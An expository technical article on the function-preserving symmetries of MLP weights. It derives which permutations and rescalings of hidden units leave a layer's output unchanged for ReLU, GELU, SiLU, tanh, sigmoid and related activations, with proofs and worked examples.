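# Activation functions and the symmetries of MLP weights: ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU and bilinear layers

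## What does it mean for a weight change to commute with an activation function?

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a neural network that alternates linear maps with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. MLP blocks hold a large share of the weights in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and very different sets of weights can give the same output on every input. A change from one such set to another is called a function-preserving change, a symmetry or a gauge freedom. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) attribute a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks to these symmetries.

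The activation function largely determines which weight changes leave the function a layer computes unchanged. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is a smooth function with a similar shape. SwiGLU layers pass one linear map of the input through a smooth activation and multiply the result by a second linear map, while bilinear layers multiply the two maps with no activation. Anyone interpreting a weight matrix or comparing the weights of two networks has to know which features of the weights are fixed by the function the layer computes and which can vary without changing it.

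### One layer, written out

The basic object is a block of two linear maps with an activation σ between them:

y = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

Here x is a vector of d inputs, W_in is an n × d matrix, b is a vector of n biases and W_out is an m × n matrix. The function σ acts on each coordinate separately. Many networks also add a bias to y, but the formula omits this bias because it has almost no effect on what follows.

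The block has n hidden units. Hidden unit i is one coordinate of the hidden layer together with everything attached to it, namely its incoming weights w_i (row i of W_in), its bias b_i and its outgoing weights u_i (column i of W_out). Unit by unit, the block computes

y = u_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + u_n σ(w_n·x + b_n)

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Take one input, one output and two hidden units:

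y = 3σ(2x + 1) − 5σ(−x + 4)

The incoming weights are (2, −1), the biases (1, 4) and the outgoing weights (3, −5). Swapping the two units gives incoming weights (−1, 2), biases (4, 1) and outgoing weights (−5, 3). This changes all six numbers but leaves the function the same, whatever σ is. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on training such networks, that a layer of n units has n! orderings. For ten units, that is more than 3.6 million.

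A square matrix A is invertible if some matrix A⁻¹ undoes it, and GL_n is the set of invertible n × n matrices. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it reorders coordinates. A diagonal matrix has zeros off its diagonal, so it rescales each coordinate by its own factor, and it is invertible when no factor is zero. A group of matrices is a set of invertible matrices that contains the identity matrix I, the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. The n × n permutation matrices form a group, because undoing a reordering or doing two in a row gives another reordering. In this notation, the swap replaces W_in with PW_in, b with Pb and W_out with W_out P⁻¹, where P is the 2 × 2 matrix that exchanges two coordinates.

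### The intertwiner group

The activation function σ acts on every coordinate in the same way, so reordering the coordinates before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterward. If P is the permutation matrix that does the reordering, then σ(Pz) = Pσ(z) for every vector z, which is what it means for P to commute with σ.

Exact commuting is more than a network needs. It is enough that the change before σ has some linear counterpart after σ, which W_out can then absorb. If σ squares its input, for instance, tripling the input multiplies the output by nine, and dividing the outgoing weights by nine repairs the damage. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turned this looser requirement into a definition. The intertwiner group of σ at width n is the set of all A in GL_n for which some B in GL_n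 satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z in ℝⁿ

A matrix A in this set is an intertwiner. The equation must hold for every z, which rules out many matrices. For example, a 45-degree rotation of the plane is not an intertwiner for ReLU. At z = (0, −1), ReLU gives (0, 0), so the right-hand side is zero for any B. The rotation takes z to about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), so the left-hand side is not zero.

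The set really is a group. The identity I belongs to it, with B = I. If A₁ and A₂ are intertwiners with partners B₁ and B₂, then

σ(A₁A₂z) = B₁σ(A₂z) = B₁B₂σ(z)

so A₁A₂ is an intertwiner with partner B₁B₂. For inverses, put z = A⁻¹w into the definition. This gives σ(w) = Bσ(A⁻¹w), and multiplying by B⁻¹ gives σ(A⁻¹w) = B⁻¹σ(w), so A⁻¹ is an intertwiner with partner B⁻¹.

There is also a formula for B. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so that Ae_j is column j of A. The definition at z = e_j then reads σ(Ae_j) = Bσ(e_j). Placing these n equations side by side as columns gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ of a matrix means σ of each entry. If σ(I) is invertible, it follows that

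B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹

Godfrey and colleagues give a quick test for whether σ(I) is invertible. The matrix has σ(1) on its diagonal and σ(0) everywhere else, so for n ≥ 2 its eigenvalues are σ(1) − σ(0) and σ(1) + (n − 1)σ(0). It is invertible exactly when neither is zero. For ReLU, σ(I) is I, so B = σ(A). For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so σ(I) is invertible at every width.

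Only the formula requires this condition. For any non-constant σ, each A has at most one B. Changing one coordinate of z can change only that coordinate of σ(z), so the vectors σ(z) span ℝⁿ, and two matrices that agree on all of them are equal. The formula therefore gives the only candidate for B, but we still have to check it at every z, not just at the n vectors e_j.

### What an intertwiner does to the weights

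Suppose A is an intertwiner with partner B. Replace the weights (W_in, b, W_out) with (AW_in, Ab, W_out B⁻¹). The new block computes

W_out B⁻¹ σ(AW_in x + Ab) = W_out B⁻¹ σ(A(W_in x + b)) = W_out B⁻¹ B σ(W_in x + b) = y

The bias has to change along with W_in, since A must multiply the whole sum inside σ. The hidden layer's values change from σ(W_in x + b) to Bσ(W_in x + b), so the network looks different to someone who sees only the hidden layer.

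The same cancellation runs through a network of any depth. Let layer i compute h_i = σ(W_i h_{i−1} + b_i), starting from h_0 = x, and let the last layer, number k, be linear. Choose an intertwiner A_i with partner B_i for each hidden layer, independently of the others, and set

W_i′ = A_i W_i B_{i−1}⁻¹ and b_i′ = A_i b_i

with B_0 and A_k equal to the identity. Godfrey and colleagues prove by induction that the output stays the same. If the vector arriving at layer i is B_{i−1}h_{i−1} instead of h_{i−1}, the factor B_{i−1}⁻¹ inside W_i′ cancels the extra matrix. The layer then computes σ(A_i(W_i h_{i−1} + b_i)), which is B_i h_i, and the next layer is in the same position. The last layer cancels B_{k−1} and adds nothing new.

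Residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, reduce this freedom because the layers they join must all use the same matrix. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP block is exempt, because the residual connection runs around the whole block, from x to y, and the change above does not affect y.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the result on a small ReLU image classifier, which they trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to about 87% accuracy. They then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix A, froze the network up to and including that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost significantly less accuracy when A was a random ReLU intertwiner (a reordering combined with random positive rescalings) than when A was a random orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly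 with a reflection. This agrees with the algebra, since later layers can undo an intertwiner exactly by absorbing B⁻¹, whereas with probability 1 no matrix undoes a random rotation on all inputs. The experiment measures only what retraining recovered, so it tests the result's practical relevance more than its truth.

### From every invertible matrix to reorderings only

The size of the group varies greatly with the activation function. The identity activation, σ(z) = z, is at one extreme and makes the block linear. Then σ(Az) = Az, so every invertible matrix A is an intertwiner, with B = A. The block's function determines the product W_out W_in but very little about either factor. Any invertible linear mixture of the hidden units would work as well as the original units, and these mixtures form an n²-dimensional family.

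The sigmoid is at the opposite extreme, since its only intertwiners are permutations. At width one the proof takes a few lines. Suppose σ(az) = bσ(z) for every number z, with a and b non-zero, and let z grow without limit, so that σ(z) tends to 1. If a is negative, the left-hand side tends to 0, so b = 0, which contradicts the assumption. If a is positive, the left-hand side tends to 1, so b = 1. Then σ(az) = σ(z), and since the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, a = 1. The proof for wider layers uses a theorem that intertwiners of most nonlinear activations are monomial matrices, meaning a permutation matrix times an invertible diagonal one. For a layer of 100 units, the identity activation has a continuous, 10,000-dimensional family of intertwiners, while the sigmoid has a finite number, the 100! permutations.

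### Changes that work for all weights, and changes that work for some

The calculation with A and B did not use the values of W_in, b or W_out, so the same pair of matrices preserves the function for any choice of these weights. An intertwiner is universal in this sense. Zhao and colleagues' definition of a functional symmetry also requires the output to stay unchanged for all weights and inputs.

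The converse also holds, which is a good reason to take intertwiners as the basic notion. Suppose that for a fixed invertible matrix A and a fixed matrix C, replacing (W_in, b, W_out) with (AW_in, Ab, W_out C) preserves the function for all weights. Setting x = 0, letting b range over every vector z, and letting W_out select each hidden coordinate in turn gives Cσ(Az) = σ(z) for every z. If σ is non-constant, the vectors σ(z) span ℝⁿ, so C is invertible and A is an intertwiner with partner C⁻¹. Some changes that preserve the function for all weights don't quite have this form. Reed and Marks note that a sigmoid unit can have all its weights negated if the next layer's bias is adjusted to compensate, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The constant 1 keeps this from being an intertwiner.

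Particular weights may allow more. With them, W_in x + b may reach only part of ℝⁿ, and W_out may discard some of what the hidden layer computes, so the defining equation can fail in places that never affect y. The simplest case is a pair of duplicate units, as in

y = 3σ(2x + 1) + 4σ(2x + 1)

Only the sum of the outgoing weights matters here, so 100 and −93 would work as well as 3 and 4. Adding 97 to one outgoing weight and subtracting it from the other is a weight-specific change, because it would alter the network's output in the earlier example, where the two units compute different things. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its catalogue for networks with one hidden layer. It separates generic changes, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, from changes that need redundant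 units, such as duplicates or groups of units whose contributions cancel.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and the activation tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The weights of such a network are reducible if it has redundant units, meaning that fewer hidden units could compute the same function. Reducible weights have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not be reducible. But training does not draw weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may well favour reducible weights because they are simple.

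Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering symmetry of MLPs in 1990 and asked whether the universal changes for tanh networks, reorderings and sign flips, are the only ones that preserve the network's function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that they are for one hidden layer, provided the weights are irreducible. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) state the modern version using the intertwiner group. They call weights identifiable when any other weights with the same function differ from them only by an intertwiner at each hidden layer.

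## Why do most activation functions allow only reordering and rescaling of units?

Knowing weights up to an intertwiner is informative only if there are few intertwiners. The identity activation admits every invertible matrix as an intertwiner, but nearly every other activation has a much smaller group. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the intertwiners of these other activations are monomial matrices, which can only reorder the hidden units and multiply each one by its own non-zero factor. The set of allowed factors depends on σ and ranges from all non-zero numbers to just 1.

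### What goes wrong when a matrix mixes two units

Take a ReLU layer with two hidden units, and let A add the second coordinate to the first, so that A(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂, z₂). If A had a partner B, the first row of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) would read

σ(z₁ + z₂) = b₁₁σ(z₁) + b₁₂σ(z₂)

Setting z = (1, 0) gives b₁₁ = 1, and setting z = (0, 1) gives b₁₂ = 1. But at z = (1, −1) the left-hand side is σ(0) = 0 and the right-hand side is 1, so no B works.

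The left-hand side applies σ to a mixture of coordinates, while the right-hand side is a sum of functions of one coordinate each. The two can be equal only if σ is affine, meaning that it has the form αz + β and its graph is a straight line. The theorem is that if σ is continuous, differentiable except at finitely many points, and not affine, then every intertwiner of σ is a monomial matrix.

Godfrey and colleagues word the last condition as "non-constant, non-linear", but their proof requires σ to have a varying slope, which excludes all affine functions. The exclusion is necessary because, for σ(z) = z + 1, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1) is an intertwiner but is not monomial. It is an intertwiner because each row sums to 1, so the added constants match.

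### The proof

Suppose σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, and write a_ij and b_ij for the entries of A and B. Row i of the equation is

σ(s) = b_i1 σ(z₁) + … + b_in σ(z_n), where s = a_i1 z₁ + … + a_in z_n

Differentiate both sides with respect to one coordinate, z_j. On the right, only one term contains z_j. On the left, the chain rule brings out the factor a_ij. At any point where σ is differentiable at both s and z_j, this gives

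a_ij σ′(s) = b_ij σ′(z_j)

Now suppose row i has two non-zero entries, a_ij and a_ik. Hold z_j fixed at a value where σ is differentiable, and hold every other coordinate fixed except z_k. The right-hand side is then a fixed number. But a_ik is not zero, so moving z_k carries s along the whole real line. Dividing by a_ij gives

σ′(s) = (b_ij / a_ij) σ′(z_j)

for every s at which σ has a derivative. So σ has the same slope everywhere except perhaps at finitely many points. A continuous function like that is a straight line, which contradicts the assumption that σ is not affine. Each row of A therefore has at most one non-zero entry.

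Since A is invertible, it has no row or column of zeros. Each row therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and these n entries lie in n different columns. So A is a permutation matrix times an invertible diagonal matrix.

The proof uses continuity only to conclude that a function with constant slope is a straight line. This conclusion can fail without continuity, since a step function has slope zero wherever its slope is defined but is not affine. The proof uses differentiability only to derive the equation between σ′(s) and σ′(z_j), and Godfrey and colleagues suspected in a footnote that the theorem doesn't need it. An argument in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that they were right. The paper works with the stricter requirement B = A, but the argument carries over to any B.

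Let f(z) = σ(z) − σ(0). In row i, set every coordinate to zero except z_j = x and z_k = y, and subtract the same equation at z = 0. The result is

f(a_ij x + a_ik y) = b_ij f(x) + b_ik f(y)

Putting y = 0 shows that b_ij f(x) = f(a_ij x), and putting x = 0 shows that b_ik f(y) = f(a_ik y). With u = a_ij x and v = a_ik y, which can be any two numbers because neither entry is zero, the equation becomes

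f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v)

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of z, so σ is again affine. The monomial theorem therefore holds for every continuous non-affine activation, however many corners it has.

The proof is quicker for particular activations. When σ has a continuous second derivative, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, differentiate both sides once in z_j and once in z_k. The right-hand side vanishes because no term contains both coordinates, and the left-hand side becomes a_ij a_ik σ″(s). Since σ″ is non-zero somewhere, either a_ij or a_ik must be zero. For ReLU, they compare creases instead. The left-hand side has a crease wherever s = 0, while the right-hand side can have creases only where some coordinate is zero. In the two-unit example above, the left-hand side has a crease along the line z₁ +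 z₂ = 0, which no term on the right-hand side can produce.

### One equation for each unit

Let A = PD be an intertwiner, with P a permutation matrix and D diagonal. Every permutation matrix is an intertwiner and intertwiners form a group, so D = P⁻¹A is one too. Let λ₁, …, λ_n be the diagonal entries of D, and let E be its partner. Row i now reads

σ(λ_i z_i) = e_i1 σ(z₁) + … + e_in σ(z_n)

The left-hand side does not change when another coordinate z_j changes. Since σ is not constant, e_ij must be zero for every j other than i, and E is diagonal as well. Writing μ for the remaining entry in the row and dropping the index leaves the scalar equation:

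σ(λz) = μσ(z) for every number z

For a hidden unit, this means that multiplying its incoming weights and bias by λ multiplies its activation by μ, and dividing its outgoing weights by μ restores the output. Each unit can have its own λ. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) calls these changes scaling symmetries and builds them into metanetworks, neural networks that take the weights of other networks as input. These metanetworks outperformed common baselines on networks with ReLU, tanh and sine activations.

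Products and inverses of allowed factors are also allowed, and the μ of a product is the product of the μ's. Applying the factor −1 twice changes nothing, so its μ satisfies μ² = 1. Therefore −1 is allowed exactly when σ is even (σ(−z) = σ(z)) or odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)).

The value of σ at zero settles several activations immediately. Putting z = 0 gives σ(0) = μσ(0), so μ = 1 whenever σ(0) is not zero. Suppose that some λ with absolute value below 1 then satisfies σ(λz) = σ(z). (If the absolute value is above 1, use 1/λ instead.) Applying the equation repeatedly gives

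σ(z) = σ(λz) = σ(λ²z) = σ(λ³z) = …

The arguments shrink towards zero, so by continuity σ(z) = σ(0) for every z, and σ is constant. A non-constant activation with σ(0) ≠ 0 therefore allows at most λ = 1 and λ = −1. The Gaussian e^(−z²/2) is even and allows both, with μ = 1. The sigmoid is neither even nor odd, so it allows only λ = 1.

### Activations that allow every positive factor

ReLU satisfies max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z) for every positive λ, because multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign of z. More generally, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines a positively p-homogeneous activation as one with σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for every positive c. If a continuous σ satisfies the scalar equation for every positive λ, with μ allowed to depend on λ, then σ must be homogeneous in this sense, with μ = λ^p.

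To see this, choose a point z₀ where σ is not zero. Then μ(λ) = σ(λz₀)/σ(z₀), so μ varies continuously with λ. It is never zero, and it equals 1 at λ = 1, so it is always positive. It also satisfies μ(λλ′) = μ(λ)μ(λ′). Taking logarithms turns these products into sums: the function g(t) = log μ(eᵗ) satisfies g(t + t′) = g(t) + g(t′). As before, continuity forces g(t) = pt for some number p, which means μ = λ^p. Setting z = 1 and then z = −1 in the scalar equation gives the whole function:

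σ(z) = c₊ z^p for z > 0, and σ(z) = c₋ |z|^p for z < 0

Here c₊ = σ(1) and c₋ = σ(−1). The exponent p must be positive, because a negative p would make σ unbounded near zero and p = 0 would make it constant. An activation that allows every positive rescaling is therefore a power law on each half-line, with the same exponent on both sides but possibly different coefficients.

ReLU has p = 1, c₊ = 1 and c₋ = 0. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope s instead of replacing them with zero, has p = 1, c₊ = 1 and c₋ = −s. The absolute value has p = 1 and both coefficients equal to 1, and the monomial z^d has p = d. Squared ReLU, max(0, z)², has p = 2, so its incoming and outgoing factors differ:

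3 max(0, 2x + 1)² = ¾ max(0, 4x + 2)²

Doubling the incoming weight and the bias quadruples the activation, so the outgoing weight must drop from 3 to ¾ to keep the output unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) derives the same rule for whole layers of rectified powers. Scaling by a positive diagonal matrix D before the activation is equivalent to scaling by D^α after it, where α is the power.

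A function in this family allows negative factors only if it is even or odd, which requires c₋ = c₊ or c₋ = −c₊. It then allows every non-zero λ. Monomials and the absolute value allow negative factors, while ReLU and squared ReLU do not. Leaky ReLU would allow them only with slope 1, where it is the identity, or slope −1, where it is the absolute value.

### Smooth activations

Smooth functions with σ(0) = 0 need another test, which uses their derivatives at zero. Differentiating the scalar equation k times and then setting z = 0 gives

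λᵏ σ⁽ᵏ⁾(0) = μ σ⁽ᵏ⁾(0)

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Whenever that derivative is non-zero, μ must equal λᵏ. If the derivatives of orders p and q are both non-zero, then λ^p = λ^q. The only real solutions are λ = 1 and, when q − p is even, λ = −1.

The series for tanh begins z − z³/3, so its first and third derivatives at zero are non-zero, and λ can only be 1 or −1. Both values work because tanh is odd. SwiGLU layers apply SiLU, the function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to their gate. SiLU and GELU both have non-zero first and second derivatives at zero, so λ can only be 1. Li and colleagues compute the coefficient of z² as 1/√(2π), about 0.40, for GELU and ¼ for SiLU.

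The argument for GELU and SiLU uses both derivatives because μ need not equal λ. Li and colleagues assume μ = λ, as does *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) when it states that GELU, SiLU and the logistic function (another name for the sigmoid) admit no nontrivial scaling. Under that assumption, a non-zero second derivative is enough, since λ = λ² gives λ = 1. Without it, a non-zero second derivative is not enough, because z² has one and still allows every non-zero factor. The conclusion still holds for GELU and SiLU because their first derivatives are also non-zero.

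What if only one derivative at zero is non-zero, say the one of order p? Near zero, σ(w) is then approximately cw^p for some non-zero c, and μ = λ^p. Suppose an allowed λ has absolute value below 1. Applying the scalar equation m times and rearranging gives

σ(z) = σ(λᵐz) / λ^(pm)

As m grows, λᵐz approaches zero and the right-hand side approaches cz^p. The left-hand side does not depend on m, so σ(z) = cz^p exactly. The remaining possibility is a non-constant function whose derivatives all vanish at zero. Such a function shrinks faster than every power of z near zero, but σ(λᵐz) = μᵐσ(z) shrinks only as fast as some power, so this case is impossible. A smooth activation that allows any factor other than 1 and −1 must therefore be a monomial.

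### A function that allows only powers of two

ReLU has a corner at zero, so the argument from derivatives does not apply to it, and it allows every positive factor. Could a function with bad behaviour at zero allow some factors besides 1 and −1 but not all the positive ones? An example is

σ(z) = z(2 + sin(2π log₂|z|)), with σ(0) = 0

This function is continuous, since |σ(z)| ≤ 3|z|, and differentiable everywhere except at zero, so the monomial theorem applies. Doubling z adds 1 to log₂|z|, which moves the sine forward by one period, so σ(2z) = 2σ(z). It follows that every integer power of two, including ½ and ¼, is an allowed factor with μ = λ. The function is also odd, so the negatives of these factors, such as −2 and −½, are allowed too.

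No other factor does. For λ = √2, the ratio σ(λz)/σ(z) is about 1.41 at z = 1 but about 0.47 at z = 2^(1/4), so no single μ fits both. For a general positive λ, write θ = 2π log₂|z| and φ = 2π log₂λ. The scalar equation becomes

λ(2 + sin(θ + φ)) = μ(2 + sin θ) for every θ

The left-hand side has maximum 3λ and the right-hand side has maximum 3μ, so μ = λ. Then sin(θ + φ) = sin θ for every θ, so φ is a multiple of 2π and log₂λ is a whole number. The intertwiners of this σ are exactly the monomial matrices whose non-zero entries are plus or minus powers of two.

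Pacini and colleagues describe the whole family this function belongs to. For any b above 1, one can start with a continuous curve over the interval from 1 to b whose final height is b times its initial height. Repeating this curve at every larger and smaller scale gives a function with σ(bz) = bσ(z). Negative inputs can use a second such curve. They also show why the allowed positive factors must be either a discrete set or all positive numbers. The logarithms of these factors are closed under addition and subtraction. A set of real numbers with that property contains only zero, consists of the integer multiples of one number, or comes arbitrarily close to every real number. In the last case, continuity extends the scalar equation to every positive λ.

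No practical network is likely to use such a function, but the example shows that an activation can satisfy σ(2z) = 2σ(z) at every z without being positively homogeneous. It also shows that an odd activation is not necessarily limited to sign flips, although a remark by Shahverdi and colleagues about odd and even activations might suggest that it is. Among smooth activations, monomials are the only exceptions to their rule.

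### The allowed factors

Each hidden unit's λ can be any allowed value in the table, independent of the other units. Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights and bias by λ and divides its outgoing weights by μ.

| Activation | Allowed λ | Resulting μ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, z | every λ ≠ 0 | λ |
| ReLU, max(0, z) | every λ > 0 | λ |
| Leaky ReLU, slope between 0 and 1 for z < 0 | every λ > 0 | λ |
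| Squared ReLU, max(0, z)² | every λ > 0 | λ² |
| Absolute value, \|z\| | every λ ≠ 0 | \|λ\| |
| Monomial, z^d with d ≥ 2 | every λ ≠ 0 | λ^d |
| tanh | 1 and −1 | λ |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, e^(−z²/2) | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1 | 1 |
| SiLU | 1 | 1 |

For every activation in the table except the identity, the intertwiner group consists of these rescalings combined with permutations. Because the identity is affine, its group contains every invertible matrix, and its row shows only the diagonal ones.

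Pacini and colleagues' classification looks different because they ask which matrices commute exactly with σ, which requires μ = λ. Under this condition, squared ReLU allows only permutations, since λ² = λ leaves λ = 1, and the Gaussian no longer allows sign flips. The condition suits the design of equivariant networks, in which transforming the input, for example by rotating it, transforms each layer correspondingly. The looser condition is the right one for finding weights that compute the same function, because the outgoing weights can compensate for any μ.

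### Outside the theorem

The proof relies on A being a linear map, so it misses a symmetry of sine. The only factors sine allows are 1 and −1, but *Interfaces and Modules* points out that since sin(π − z) = sin(z), we can also replace a unit's incoming weights w with −w and its bias b with π − b, without changing its outgoing weights. No intertwiner produces this change, because it adds a constant as well as flipping a sign.

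The other essential condition is that σ acts on each coordinate separately. A radial activation does not. It has the form

σ(z) = f(‖z‖) z

where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector z and f is a function of one number. With f(r) = tanh(r)/r, for instance, the activation shortens long vectors without changing their direction. An orthogonal matrix Q preserves lengths, so

σ(Qz) = f(‖Qz‖) Qz = Q f(‖z‖) z = Qσ(z)

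and every orthogonal matrix is an intertwiner, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey. The 45-degree rotation that fails for ReLU works here, even though a radial activation can be strongly nonlinear. The proof breaks down at its first step, because changing z_j now changes every coordinate of σ(z) and the right-hand side no longer splits into functions of one coordinate. For 100 hidden units, the orthogonal matrices form a 4,950-dimensional family, compared with 100 dimensions of rescalings for ReLU.

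The restriction to reordering and rescaling matters for networks that process three-dimensional shapes. Pacini and colleagues proved that a rotation-equivariant network with non-affine coordinatewise activations can only be rotation-invariant, meaning that its output does not change when the input is rotated. Any rotation can be reached gradually from no rotation, so the matrices that represent rotations in a hidden layer must also change gradually, starting from the identity. But after a suitable rescaling of coordinates, the only matrices available are permutations, possibly with sign changes. There are finitely many of these, so no gradual change can lead from the identity to another one, and every rotation must be represented by the identity. Invariance is acceptable for recognising an object but not for marking the position of its parts. Activations that depend on a vector's length avoid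 this restriction, though Pacini and colleagues knew of no general theory for activations that combine coordinates. Gated layers such as SwiGLU also need a separate calculation, because they multiply two different functions of the input.

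## What can be rescaled in a ReLU layer, and what stays fixed?

For ReLU, every positive factor λ is allowed, and μ = λ. A hidden unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u therefore computes the same function as one with λw, λb and u/λ. Take w = (3, 4), b = 10 and a single outgoing weight u = 2, and let λ = 1/5. Then

2 max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 10) = 10 max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 2)

At x = (1, 1) the left-hand side is 2 × 17 and the right-hand side is 10 × 3.4, so both are 34. At x = (−2, −2) the expressions inside the maximum are −4 and −0.8, so both sides are zero.

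A negative factor fails because it makes the unit active on the wrong inputs. With λ = −1, the unit becomes −2 max(0, −3x₁ − 4x₂ − 10), which gives 0 at (1, 1) instead of 34, and −8 at (−2, −2) instead of 0. Changing the outgoing weight can't fix this, since the new unit is zero wherever the old one was active. But negating only w and b changes the output by a linear function of x, because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z). Other units with suitable weights can sometimes cancel that change.

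### Direction, offset and strength

If w is not zero, we can choose λ = 1/‖w‖, which gives the incoming weights length 1:

u max(0, w·x + b) = a max(0, ŵ·x + β), with ŵ = w/‖w‖, β = b/‖w‖ and a = ‖w‖u

Positive rescaling leaves the direction ŵ, the offset β and the strength a unchanged, because ‖λw‖ = λ‖w‖ and the factor λ cancels in each. These invariants are also complete, meaning that two units with the same ŵ, β and a are rescalings of each other and compute the same function. If their incoming weight vectors are w₁ and w₂, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by ‖w₂‖/‖w₁‖ and dividing its outgoing weights by the same ratio gives the second unit.

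The unit switches on at the hyperplane ŵ·x + β = 0, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The vector ŵ is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points towards the active side. The hyperplane lies at distance |β| from the origin, and the origin is on the active side when β is positive. On the active side, moving x one unit along ŵ adds a to the output. In the example, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), β = 2 and a = 10.

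Conversely, if a is not zero, the function of a single unit determines all three invariants. The function is non-zero exactly on the active side, so that region gives ŵ and β, and the slope there gives a.

With d inputs and m outputs, a unit has d + 1 + m weights and biases. Its direction has d − 1 dimensions because its length is fixed at 1, its offset has one, and its strength has m. The remaining dimension is the unit's scale. A layer of n ReLU units therefore has n continuous degrees of freedom, plus n! orderings. That is small compared with the number of weights, but each unit can be rescaled without limit, since λ can be arbitrarily large or close to zero.

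### Products of incoming and outgoing weights

The factor λ also cancels when we multiply incoming weights by outgoing ones. Let uwᵀ be the m × d matrix whose entry in row k and column j is u_k w_j. In the example, uwᵀ is the single row (6, 8) and the product ub is 20, before and after rescaling.

These products determine the unit's function except for one sign. If two units with non-zero incoming and outgoing weights have the same uwᵀ and ub, and one has parameters w, b and u, then the other has λw, λb and u/λ for some non-zero λ, which may be negative. Negating w, b and u together leaves every product unchanged but switches the side on which the unit is active, as in the failed example above. For a layer of n units, up to 2ⁿ different functions can therefore share the same products.

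*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) notes that a single unit's function depends on the products of the weights along paths through it, together with the signs of the weights. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) shows that in deep networks, apart from degenerate cases, the products along paths and the sign of each weight determine the weights up to rescaling.

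The matrices uwᵀ for all hidden units add up to W_out W_in. In a linear layer without biases, the function depends on the weights only through this sum. Rescaling and reordering ReLU units preserve not just the sum but each term in it.

### Measurements that depend on the scale

Rescaling changes several common measurements of a unit without changing the function. In the example, it reduces ‖w‖ from 5 to 1, raises the outgoing weight from 2 to 10 and lowers the activation at (1, 1) from 17 to 3.4. A unit with larger incoming weights or activations than another therefore does not necessarily matter more to the output.

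Some quantities stay the same when a ReLU unit is rescaled. One is ‖w‖‖u‖, the product of the norms of the unit's input and output weights. Another is the activation multiplied by ‖u‖, which is the size of the unit's contribution to the output. The fraction of inputs on which the unit is active and the correlation between two units' activations also stay the same.

Magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, depends on the scale. The example unit has the values 3, 4, 10 and 2. The smallest is the outgoing weight, and deleting it removes the unit's whole contribution. After rescaling, the values are 0.6, 0.8, 2 and 10. The smallest is now the first incoming weight, and deleting it only makes the unit ignore x₁.

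Rescaled copies of a network also train differently. At x = (1, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to the outgoing weight is the activation, which rescaling reduces from 17 to 3.4. The derivative with respect to each incoming weight increases from 2 to 10. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to these derivatives, so the two copies generally compute different functions after one step. Lebeurrier and colleagues use this by choosing a favourable rescaling before training. On CIFAR-10, their method reached the baseline's accuracy in about two-thirds as many epochs.

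### Paths through several layers

In a deep ReLU network, every hidden unit can have its own positive factor. Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024), in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, write out the effect on each weight: the weight from unit k to unit j in the next layer gains the factor λ_j/λ_k. Inputs and outputs keep the factor 1. Along a path from an input through two hidden units to an output, the factors multiply to

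λ₁ × (λ₂/λ₁) × (1/λ₂) = 1

so the product of the weights along the path does not change. For example, a path with weights 2, 3 and 5 has product 30. If λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = ½, the weights become 8, 0.375 and 10, and their product is still 30. A bias starts a path of its own at its unit, and the same cancellation applies.

Path products also give a formula for the network's output. An active ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. Each output is therefore a sum over the paths that lead to it and pass only through active hidden units. Each path contributes its product times the input it starts from, or times 1 if it starts from a bias. Positive rescaling changes neither the path products nor which units are active, so every term in the sum stays the same.

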